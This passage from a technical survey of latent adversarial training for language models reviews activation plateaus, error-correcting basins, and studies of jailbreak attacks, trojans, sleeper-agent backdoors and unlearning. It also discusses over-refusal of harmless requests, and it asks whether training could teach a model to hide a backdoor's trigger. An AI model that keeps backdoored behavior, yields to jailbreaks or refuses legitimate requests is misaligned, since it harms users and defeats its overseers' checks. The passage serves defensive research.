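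| Low-dimensional subspace | δ = Uc, where U has k perpendicular columns of length 1 and ‖c‖ ≤ ε | the changes that matter are combinations of k known directions |
| Concept directions | δ = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, with a limit on each aᵢ | someone has found every direction that matters and knows how far each can move |
| Shared by all tokens | δₜ = aₜv at each token position t | one cause, such as a change of language, affects the whole text |
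| Dependent on the activation | δ = Δ(h), with ‖Δ(h)‖ ≤ γ‖h‖ | the error arises in the computation and grows with the signal |

An adversary limited to changing 10 of 4,096 units still has more than 10²⁹ ways to choose them. Restricting the perturbation to a fixed ten-dimensional subspace leaves far less choice, because the adversary sets only ten numbers. A random vector has only about 5% of its length inside such a subspace, so a model that withstands random noise of length 6 may never have been exposed to a perturbation of length 6 within the subspace.

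A perturbation model that uses concept directions also needs to limit their coefficients. Language models probably represent more concepts than their activations have entries, an arrangement called superposition. This is possible because a high-dimensional space can hold more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Any 4,096 independent directions span the whole space of a 4,096-entry activation, so an adversary who can combine them freely can produce any perturbation.

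Sharing a perturbation's direction across tokens also reduces how many numbers an adversary can choose. For a prompt of 100 tokens with 4,096 entries each, an unrestricted adversary chooses 409,600 numbers. If the direction is the same for every token and only the amount varies, the adversary chooses about 4,200.

The activation-dependent structure is the true counterpart of an uncertainty block. If a layer multiplies h by W + E instead of W, for example because of rounding in the stored weights, the error adds Eh to the result. For a single activation, this structure restricts nothing beyond the size. Any δ of length at most γ‖h‖ is possible, because the matrix Δ = δhᵀ/‖h‖² turns h into exactly δ and has a gain of at most γ. The structure only matters when the same Δ acts on several activations. If Δ is linear with gain γ, then

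‖Δh₁ − Δh₂‖ ≤ γ‖h₁ − h₂‖,

so it cannot push two nearly identical activations in opposite directions. Latent adversarial training lets the adversary choose a new δ for each example, so it allows combinations of changes that no single faulty matrix could cause.

### Stable regions

The right structure for a language model depends partly on how the model responds to different directions. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts and moved in a straight line from one activation to the other. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" replacing "very". At 50 points along the line, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final activation had moved.

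In Qwen2-0.5B, the output for this pair hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. For similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate, which suggests that both activations lay in the same region.

They also counted the gates in the last layer whose sign differed between the two ends of the path. Gates are MLP units that control how much of a signal passes through. Typically, hundreds or thousands of them switched sign while the output crossed a single boundary. In a simple network that sets negative values to zero, each pattern of signs corresponds to a region, called a polytope, in which the network is linear. The stable regions therefore seem to be much larger than polytopes, and much of a model's internal arithmetic can change without affecting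 its behavior.

A larger test ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books through models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and after more training, and the curves for untrained models were almost straight. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. They think the regions correspond to differences in meaning. However, the pairs with the gentlest curves all shared a last token, and the pairs with the steepest curves did not. Because the experiment replaced the last token's activation after only one layer, the regions may reflect which token came last more than what the prompt meant.

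Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced where the flat parts come from in GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the flat parts slightly flatter and the boundary sharper. Holding the MLP outputs fixed along the path removed the flat parts, while fixing the attention outputs made little difference. The Jacobian of the MLP blocks was largest at the boundary. A gain measured at an ordinary activation is therefore too low for any perturbation set that extends across a boundary.

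### Choosing a random baseline

These experiments followed Stefan Heimersheim's *Interim research report* of July 2024 on GPT-2 small. Heimersheim rotated activations without changing their length. For activations from real text, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves an activation by 68% of its length. For random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output changed almost immediately.

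Rotating towards another real activation ended the flat part sooner than rotating towards a covariance-matched random point, and rotating in a uniformly random direction had much less effect than either. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with straight-line moves from 1,000 activations, whose typical length was about 56. The output changed most steeply at an average distance of 20.6 towards real activations and 26.2 towards random ones, though the two distributions of distances overlapped considerably.

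Heimersheim later became less confident in this comparison. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, by Lee and Heimersheim, introduced a better baseline for random directions, and one apparently abnormal effect from earlier work disappeared. Heimersheim thinks the weaker baseline may also largely explain the difference between real and random directions. Whether a model tolerates "random perturbations" of some size therefore depends heavily on how the researcher sampled them.

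### Feature-specific error correction

Superposition gives a theoretical reason to expect that some directions matter more than others. If a model has more concept directions, or features, than dimensions, each active feature also produces small components along others. A model that computes with these features has to suppress those components while still responding to features that are present. It should therefore respond more strongly to a perturbation along one feature than to an equally large perturbation spread over several.

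Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. They took the last-token activations of 30 short texts after layer 2 and rotated each one towards a chosen direction. They measured how far this moved the activation at the second-to-last layer and took the median over the 30 texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this median exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the smaller of the two maximum responses.

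They then rotated the activations towards mixtures of the two directions. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the breaking angles for the pure directions, and let x and y be the two components of a mixture at the point where it breaks the plateau. The measurements fit the curve

(x/s₁)ᵖ + (y/s₂)ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, the curve is an ellipse and the model treats the pure directions and their mixtures alike. If p is above 2, the curve bulges outwards, so a mixture needs a larger push than when p is 2. As p grows without limit, the curve approaches a rectangle, in which each direction has an independent threshold.

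| Kind of direction | How it was obtained | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | average difference between paired prompts that differ in one concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | a search for directions that change later activations most | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random difference | average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
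| Random | uniform sampling | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |
| Principal components | directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |

The contrastive directions covered 33 concepts, including refusal, honesty, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Their mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layers, the response measure or the text source, and when they repeated the test on five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The exponent p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0 as they rotated the directions away from the concepts. The result for principal components also suggests that a subspace fitted to the variation in the data would not identify the directions that the model treats specially.

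The effect is small, though. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a perturbation along one direction to break the plateau, which is only 6% larger when p = 2.42. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4. In one version of that network, perturbations along either of two features broke the plateau at sizes of 4.1 to 4.3, an even mixture of the two at 4.70, and random directions at 5.93.

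Differences in sensitivity between single directions matter more for a guarantee than the exponent, which by design does not measure them. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the response by the change in the model's output probabilities, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. A ball's radius is limited by the most sensitive direction it contains, so the ball excludes most of the perturbations that the other directions can tolerate. An ellipse through the breaking points of two pure directions would include more of them, and for p above 2 it stays inside the measured boundary. But that boundary is a median, so it gives no limit for inputs that respond to smaller perturbations.

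Plateaus may have causes other than error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest they might reflect general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to move unusual activations back towards the usual ones. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with a high p found some that did not behave like features, so the exponent alone cannot provide a complete list of directions to guard.

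### Error-correcting basins

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compares activations from real text with three kinds of synthetic activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Norm-matched activations had random directions and realistic lengths. Shuffled activations took each entry from a different real activation, which preserved how much each neuron varies. Gaussian activations had the same mean and covariance as the real ones.

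To study the space around an activation, the researchers rotated the activation through a full circle and passed each point on the circle through one or more layers. They first compared each point's length before and after the layers. Natural activations grew moderately and lay in a zone surrounded by points that grew much more. Norm-matched activations lay outside such zones, while shuffled and Gaussian activations lay inside them but shrank at many layers.

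A threshold on this growth separated natural from Gaussian activations well at many layers. Finlayson and colleagues measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that ranking by growth orders a random pair of one natural and one Gaussian activation correctly. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. At the best layers, AUROC was 0.983 for Llama, 0.997 for OLMo and 0.965 for Qwen. At the last layers they tested in Llama and Qwen, it was close to 0.5.

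They also measured how fast the output changed as they rotated one natural activation towards another. The output changed slowly near each activation and quickly in between, so the two lay in separate basins with a barrier between them. Pairs of synthetic activations usually shared a basin. The height of the barrier distinguished natural from synthetic pairs with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996.

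These results show a weakness of the covariance-weighted distance. Gaussian activations have the same mean and covariance as natural ones, so an ellipsoid fitted to natural activations contains a similar fraction of each. But the model's layers process the two kinds differently, so an activation inside the ellipsoid can still be unlike any that real text produces.

After several layers, the synthetic activations began to grow at about the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers move unusual activations into natural basins. If they are right, a model may recover from many large perturbations that no input could cause. But a natural basin isn't necessarily a safe one. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers lay in different basins along the refusal direction, and an attacker would want to move an activation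 from the refusal basin into the compliant one. Moving the activation of just the first response token the other way, into the refusal basin, made the model refuse to answer "Why is the sky blue?".

The distance to the next basin also varies between activations. Finlayson and colleagues added a direction that makes the model continue English text in Chinese. On text from outside the tuning data, adding a tuned, fixed amount of this direction still produced non-Chinese tokens 8.18% of the time. Choosing the amount separately for each activation, so that the activation landed in the middle of the neighbouring basin, reduced this to 6.61%. This modest improvement suggests that a perturbation of the same radius leaves some activations well inside their basin and carries others across the boundary. Finlayson and colleagues describe the work as largely exploratory, and several of their experiments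 removed all the preceding text except a start marker.

### Independent noise and shared drift

All these tests changed one token's activation at a time, or treated tokens separately. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of perturbing every token in a text. Independent noise adds a separate random vector to each token's embedding. Shared drift picks one random direction for the whole text and moves each embedding forwards or backwards along it by a random amount. The paper tested two versions of a small GPT with 27.5 million parameters and 384-dimensional embeddings, one trained in the ordinary way and the other with a penalty that keeps attention away from unstable configurations.

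Their noise settings are not directly comparable, because σ applies to each entry in the first case and to the whole vector in the second. Multiplying the first σ by √384 (about 19.6) puts both in terms of the typical length of the noise per token. The table shows the factor by which perplexity on Wikipedia text increased.

| Perturbation | Typical length per token | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
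|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 2.9 | 525 | 181 |
| Shared drift | 3.0 | 202 | 136 |
| Independent noise | 4.9 | 776 | 365 |
| Shared drift | 4.5 | 330 | 208 |
| Shared drift | 6.0 | 419 | 273 |

At similar lengths, independent noise did more damage than drift, including on a second dataset of simple books. This may be partly because noise moves every token by almost the same distance, while drift moves about a third of them by less than 0.43 times the typical length. At a length of 2.9, noise made the ordinary model about as bad as uniform guessing among its 8,192 possible tokens.

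The penalty reduced the damage from both kinds of perturbation. At the largest settings, it cut the increase by 53% for noise and 35% for drift, but it did not help against the weakest noise, of length 1. Robustness to one kind of perturbation can therefore carry over only partly to another. The shared direction was random too, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an adversary chose a direction and applied it to every token.

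### What justifies leaving a direction out

Given the plateaus and basins, language models plausibly tolerate large changes in most directions. This tolerance would help against faults that resemble random noise. If a million random perturbations cause no failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million real faults would cause one, as long as the faults follow the same distribution as the perturbations.

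The same million tests give almost no assurance against an adversary. Suppose a model with 4,096-entry activations fails whenever an activation moves by more than 1 along one particular direction. A random perturbation of length 6 has a chance of less than one in 10²⁵ of causing this failure, while an adversary who knows the direction needs a perturbation of length just over 1. The problem is milder for perturbed text. The gradient-based attack that Chan and colleagues ran on GPT-2 also did more harm than random substitutions in their other five models, even at 5% corruption.

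Restricting the adversary to known concept directions makes the search for a worst case much easier. But 33 concept directions leave at least 4,063 of 4,096 dimensions uncovered, and a hidden trigger could act along a direction that nobody has named. Training can also change the concept directions, so a list made before training may be out of date afterward.

Another problem with a fixed list is that the harmful direction can depend on the prompt. Hu and colleagues tested rewordings of multiple-choice questions with the answers in four different orders. Of the 32 rewordings that caused an error, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four. They then tried to correct the errors at layer 54, this time by changing the attention output. A correction computed from the same question in the same order worked in 16 of 37 cases. Corrections from other questions with the same answer letter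 worked in 10 of 148 trials, and random ones never worked. So the errors have something in common, but one shared direction would miss most of them.

The best reason to leave a direction out is a proof that no input or fault of concern can move the activation that way. Such a proof can come from the architecture. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single attention head can write only to a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. If the only concern is a fault in that head, a perturbation set at the point where it writes can safely omit directions outside that subspace. Prompts affect every head and every MLP block, so no comparable restriction is available for them.

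It would also be enough to prove that changes along the direction don't affect the later layers' output. Lengthening an activation just before the final normalisation, for instance, has practically no effect on the output. A Jacobian with a large null space doesn't prove this in general, because it describes only very small changes at one activation. Sensitivity can rise sharply at the boundary of a stable region, so the proof would have to cover every point in the perturbation set.

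When neither proof is available, one can keep the omitted directions but bound changes along them more tightly. Suppose a certificate shows that changes within a chosen subspace never reduce the model's margin below 4, and that adding a change in any other direction lowers the margin by at most 20 per unit of length. The margin then stays positive as long as the part of the change outside the subspace is shorter than 4/20 = 0.2. The coverage argument has to show that real inputs always move the activation less than 0.2 outside the subspace. If some move it further, the set needs more directions or the later layers need a lower gain.

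## Choosing the layers to perturb, and what training there has achieved

A guarantee about hidden activations needs both coverage and robustness, and the layer where we cut the network affects how hard each is to establish. The relevant changes are easy to describe at an early layer, but most of the network remains to be certified. Cutting at a late layer leaves little to certify, but describing the activations that inputs can produce there is as hard as the original problem.

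### Early and late cuts

At the embedding layer, each token has one fixed vector, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 possible activations at each position, and anyone with the weights can list them. If an attacker can replace up to three tokens of a prompt, the perturbation set S can contain exactly the changes those replacements could cause. But g, the part after the cut, is then almost the whole network, and a certificate has to bound the effect of those changes through every later layer.

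If the cut comes after the last layer, the activation is the list of output scores and g does nothing. Robustness is then trivial to check, because a change is harmless whenever it leaves the margin positive. All the difficulty is in coverage, which requires a proof that no input of concern can make the margin negative.

Reachable activations are already hard to describe after one attention block, because the activation at position 20 can depend on all 20 tokens so far and take up to 10¹⁰⁰ different values. These values are still isolated points. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector to one prompt's activation almost surely gives a point that no prompt produces at any position, and extends the result to steering vectors computed from real prompts. The theorem concerns only exact matches, so it doesn't identify regions that S can safely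 leave out.

For changes that start at the input, splitting the network at a middle layer usually adds work. S needs a simple shape, and a simple shape that contains the hidden changes also contains changes that no input causes, as the ball did in the two-layer example. But if the fault is internal, such as a damaged memory cell in layer 12, it is easiest to describe at that layer. Nothing before layer 12 changes, so only the later layers need a certificate.

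People who train against latent perturbations, such as Casper and colleagues, choose middle layers because they expect a network to represent concepts more compactly and abstractly there. That should make failures easier to trigger, which is a reason to expect the training to help, but it doesn't establish coverage.

### What a cut has to include

The coverage argument works only if f(x) contains everything that the later layers receive. In a transformer, layer 9 uses each position's residual stream and, through attention, the streams at other positions. The streams at all positions after layer 8 therefore contain everything the later layers receive in that pass through the model. If f(x) omits any of these streams, a change can reach the output without passing through f(x).

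Suppose S covers only the last token's stream after layer 8, and an attacker changes a word early in the prompt. At layer 9, the last token's attention reads the altered word's own stream and picks up a change that S doesn't include. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* derives a bound for this leak. It considers a defence that restores the last token's activation almost to its clean value but leaves the attacked positions before it uncorrected. The resulting change in the last token's attention output is at least

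‖Σₜ αₜWΔₜ‖ − E.

Here Δₜ is the remaining change at position t, αₜ is the share of the last token's attention that goes to position t, and W is the matrix that attention applies to its inputs. E combines the error left at the last token with the effect of shifts in the attention shares. Suppose two attacked positions each receive 20% of the attention, and W turns their changes into vectors of length 5 in the same direction. The sum then has length 2, however well the defence corrects the last token. The bound is informative only when E is smaller than the length of the sum.

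The leak also appears in the same paper's experiments, which trained Pythia-1.4B to classify film reviews and tested it against an attack that appends adversarial tokens to a review. The attack succeeded 61% of the time when the defence corrected only the last token at layer 12, and 26% of the time when it corrected the last 20 tokens.

A single attention head doesn't work as a cut either, because changes can bypass it through the other heads, the MLP blocks and the residual stream. A smaller problem is that prompts of different lengths have different numbers of positions, so f(x′) − f(x) is undefined until the shorter prompt is padded.

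Response positions also complicate coverage. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) perturbs only the prompt positions, because the model and the adversary are trained toward different responses. But after the first attention block, a real change to the prompt also alters the streams at the response positions, so perturbing only the prompt positions gives a complete cut only at the embedding layer. During generation, the model also runs again for each new token and reads stored results from earlier positions at every layer, including those below the cut, so coverage has to hold for each of these passes.

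### Several layers at once

If S already covers a complete cut at one layer, perturbing other layers does not cover any more inputs. But it makes the guarantee stronger and harder to prove, since the model must withstand every combination of changes. This larger set suits faults that can occur in many layers during one pass, such as rounding errors.

Combining changes from different layers requires a common measure of size. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, define the all-layer margin as the smallest combined change across all layers that makes a classifier wrong. *CAT* (2020), a paper on adversarial training, writes out the calculation:

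h₁ = f₁(x) + δ₁‖x‖

hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + δᵢ‖hᵢ₋₁‖

combined size = √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₖ‖²).

Each δᵢ is multiplied by the length of the vector that enters layer i, so a δᵢ of length 0.1 allows a change of length 2 where that vector has length 20, and 6 where it has length 60. Wei and Ma use the margin to derive a generalisation bound, which limits a classifier's average error on new data from the same source as its training data. It therefore isn't a certificate for any particular input.

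Sheshadri and colleagues instead give each layer its own L2 limit. If four layers each have a limit of 6, the largest combined change is √(4 × 36) = 12, ignoring the scaling by activation length. A shared limit of 12 would also allow a change of 6 at every layer, as well as a single change of 12 at one layer.

In the residual stream, changes at different layers can add up. Four changes of length 6 in the same direction sum to 24 by the last perturbed layer if the layers in between don't alter them. An adversary that perturbs several layers can therefore cause failures that an adversary with the same radius at a single layer cannot. Even a change of 24 can't raise the trigger activation in the RSA-2048 example from 0 to above 50 unless some layer amplifies it.

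### Latent, input and random perturbations compared

Casper and colleagues compared three kinds of training perturbation: adversarial changes to the input, adversarial changes to a hidden layer, and random hidden-layer changes with the same norm as the adversarial ones. For text, they applied the input changes to the embeddings. In each experiment they planted trojans in a model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with one of the three methods. They repeated this with several perturbation radii and saved the model at several points in training.

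Each saved model is a point on a plot of performance on ordinary data against robustness. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures, and a larger area under it means that better trade-offs are available.

The image experiment used a ResNet-50 classifier and the ImageNet dataset, with eight trojans. A small patch pasted into the image triggered four of them, and a natural feature of the scene triggered the other four. The latent adversary perturbed the output of the last residual block, near the end of the network. Casper and colleagues tested the models on the trojans and on 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Latent training improved the area by 68% more than input-space training did for both the unfamiliar attacks and the patch trojans, and by 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans. Input-space training made most of the saved models more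 vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

The differences were much smaller for text classification. DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer language model, learned to recognise descriptions of people being injured, and the latent adversary perturbed layer 3. Latent-space training outperformed embedding-space training by 1.1% for attacks written by people and 1.0% for trojans.

For text generation, Casper and colleagues perturbed layer 4 of the 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat. They tried to make the model forget undesirable text and eight trojans, using two datasets and the same trojans with each. Latent training was better at removing undesirable text with BeaverTails, but the methods were about equal with Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected answers. For removing trojans, latent training was better with Anthropic's data and embedding-space training was better with BeaverTails. In some configurations,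 all three methods made a trojan more entrenched.

Latent training had an advantage in this comparison because Casper and colleagues tried several layers and looked for one with high clean and robust performance, whereas input-space training has no layer to choose. They report that latent training in the best layer usually outperforms input-space training, but is less predictable and takes more effort to configure. A developer facing an unknown trojan wouldn't know which layer is best. The layer that worked for images was near the output, while those that worked for text were near the input.

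### Targeted adversaries

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a specific harmful response to aim for. Training against adversaries without a target worked about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. They tried various layers and settled on four spaced evenly through the network, and they chose the perturbation radius by searching over values.

Their jailbreak experiments started from refusal training, which makes harmless responses to harmful requests more likely and harmful responses less likely. They then added adversaries at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

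| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of a response | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Token search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Token search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

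The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The last column combines embedding and latent adversaries, so it doesn't show how much the latent layers contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding adversaries alone on Llama-2-7B-chat, and these brought every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less. Adding the latent layers gave the best average robustness, but it could lower those rates by only a few more percentage points.

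The combined method also needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, a defence that trains on adversarial text, and did as well or better on all but one measure. Sheshadri and colleagues still found ways to jailbreak the trained Llama-3 model by hand, including by presenting a harmful request as a history question.

For backdoors, they used five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared. They assumed the defender didn't know the keyword and had only a rough idea of the harmful behavior. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one backdoor, the average score with the keyword present was −10.1 originally, −4.3 after ordinary preference training (which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers) and 2.5 after preference training with latent adversaries. The same model scored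 4.0 without the keyword.

Latent training helped with all five backdoors but did not fully remove at least one of them. For that backdoor, the score after latent training was 0.0 with the keyword and 3.9 without it, so the keyword still made the answers considerably worse. Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that latent training solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which a backdoor survives safety training, is therefore too strong.

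The unlearning experiments aimed to remove particular knowledge from a model. Zephyr-7B originally answered 62.5% of questions on hazardous biology correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly, reduced this to 37.4%, and adding latent adversaries reduced it to 26.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues then retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples of the unwanted text. Accuracy rose to 63.0% in the model unlearned without latent adversaries and 55.4% in the one unlearned with them. Across their methods and subjects, this brief retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when unlearning had not used latent adversaries and 59.9% when it had, so much of the knowledge was still in the weights.

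A similar experiment was designed to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B-chat. With a plot summary in the prompt, a familiarity score fell from 0.575 to 0.116 with the baseline method and to 0.039 with latent training. The MMLU score was 1.7 percentage points lower with latent training than with the baseline.

### Robustness and refusal

Attack success also falls when a model refuses more requests of all kinds or becomes less able to answer them, so it can be a misleading measure. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* tested Qwen3-8B on harmless requests that look harmful. The original model refused 53% of them, and the model refused 99% after standard latent adversarial training.

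The paper proposes training on 66 statements about personality instead of on harmful requests. The model learns to disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while an adversary pushes its activations towards agreement. This training reduced attack success to nearly zero within 30 steps, but the model also refused 66% of harmless requests.

In a control experiment, attack success also fell when the researchers shuffled or reversed the desired answers, or used statements about unrelated traits, but the model lost much of its general ability. Some of the protection may therefore come from disrupting the model rather than teaching it about harm. A test of latent training needs to report performance on ordinary tasks and how often the model refuses harmless requests, alongside attack success.

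### Noise at vulnerable layers

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose the layers most vulnerable to noise. To find them, they gave models 100 harmful requests, added random noise at one layer at a time while the models wrote their responses, and recorded where the noise turned safe responses into unsafe ones. They then fine-tuned six models for 20 steps with noise at those layers, and averaged the resulting weights with the original ones to protect general ability.

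The paper describes the noise as minor, but the noise has the same mean and standard deviation as the activation's entries. If the mean is near zero, the noise is about as long as the activation, and adding a random vector of that length turns the activation by about 45 degrees.

Training reduced the attack's success rate on held-out cases, averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours, in all six models. The rate fell from 57% to 22% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but only from 35% to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by one to five percentage points in five models and rose in the sixth.

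The most vulnerable layer also changed in every model after training, for instance from layer 27 to layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B, so retesting only the originally weakest layer would overstate the improvement. Both the training and this test used random noise, so the results provide little evidence of robustness against a deliberate adversary. Before training, perturbations that followed the gradient succeeded 82% of the time at the weakest layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 41% for random ones.

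### Layers and radii found by search

Other papers have largely reused settings that worked before. *Efficient Safety Alignment* perturbs the same layers as the jailbreak experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* perturbs those layers except layer 30. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* perturbs four layers, at the same relative depths in models with 32, 36 and 42 layers.

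None of these choices is based on measuring how far the prompts of concern move the activations, so they provide no evidence of coverage. The experiments do show better average resistance to several kinds of attack not used in training, mostly in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but they give no certificate for any model or layer.

### A theory of embedding-space training

An adversary in the embedding space produces vectors that match no token, so it isn't obvious why training against it should help against attacks made of real text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study this question in a transformer with a single linear attention layer, which is simple enough to analyse. The prompt contains N worked examples of a linear regression problem and one new question, and the model has to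 infer the rule from the examples.

During training, an adversary moves the embedding of each example by up to ε. During testing, another adversary moves the last M examples themselves by up to ρ, before the embedding step. For the trained model, Fu and Wang prove that the expected squared error under the test attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴), plus a constant.

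The singular values of the embedding matrix, σ₁ to σ_d, measure how much it stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If there are two singular values, both equal to 1, the fraction involving σ and ε is 2 when ε is 0, 1 when ε is 1, and about 0.12 when ε is 2. So a larger radius in the embedding space gives a better bound against attacks on the input.

The bound depends on the size of ε relative to the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every singular value by 10 has the same effect on the fraction as dividing ε by 10. Fixed radii are hard to compare across language models for the same reason.

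The constant term also matters. In Fu and Wang's formula, the trained model's prediction shrinks towards zero for every question if the embedding matrix stays fixed while ε grows. In that limit the model is perfectly robust because its predictions don't depend on the examples, much like a language model that refuses every request. Its remaining error no longer depends on the attack.

The proof also relies on normally distributed data, a special starting point for training, and a simplified loss that is an upper bound on the real one. The proof limits an average over random regression problems and doesn't give a computed limit for any particular prompt, so it helps explain why embedding-space training can work but doesn't certify that a language model is robust.

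Fu and Wang used the theory to design a variant that also penalises differences between the embedding matrix's singular values. They trained six language models with a radius of 0.05 and tested them against six attacks. The table shows the success rate of one attack, GCG, and answer quality, measured by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Model | Attack success: original | Standard embedding training | Variant | Answer quality: original | Standard embedding training | Variant |
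|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

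Both methods made GCG much less successful but reduced answer quality in every model, sometimes drastically. Vicuna and Mistral gave better answers under the variant, but the new penalty may not be the reason, because Fu and Wang also lowered the weight of the adversarial part of the training loss from 0.5 to 0.1. Changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect on robustness or quality, and Fu and Wang attribute this to the optimiser. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence that the embedding matrix plays the role it has in the theory.

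### Making latent training cheaper

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training* tries to make latent training more efficient in two ways. It freezes the model and trains only a small correction to its activations, confined to a few directions. It also runs the inner attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of the MLP neurons removed. Together these changes reduce the computation per step by 29.6% on average, and the correction has at most 0.02% as many parameters as the full model.

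The more efficient method is somewhat less robust than full latent training. On film reviews, GCG succeeded in 97% of cases against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, 2% after full latent training and 15% with the more efficient method. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the figures were 99%, 10% and 26%. Placing the correction in a late layer worked much worse than in an early or middle one. The paper suggests that by then the perturbation has spread through too many layers for a small correction to remove it.

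The training's success also depended on how well the pruned copy matched the full model. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 26% of the time after training with an unpruned adversary and 33% after training with the pruned one. Removing half the neurons instead of a quarter raised GCG's success rate to 89%. Choosing the quarter at random, instead of keeping the neurons that mattered most to the loss, raised it to 95%. In the test of selection rules, accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed high for every rule, so testing only on those reviews wouldn't have revealed the difference.

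### Could training hide the switch?

Commenters on *Latent Adversarial Training* worried that the method might teach a model to hide harmful behavior instead of removing it, since either would lower the training loss.

A model can come to hide misbehavior from the adversary without intending to. Suppose it misbehaves whenever one activation exceeds 3, and the adversary may change that activation by up to 5. Gradient descent can lower the loss by removing the misbehavior or by raising the threshold to 50, and neither change requires the model to know anything about itself. This contradicts one reply, which argued that an Agent could hide misbehavior only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them, which would require it to deliberately influence its own training.

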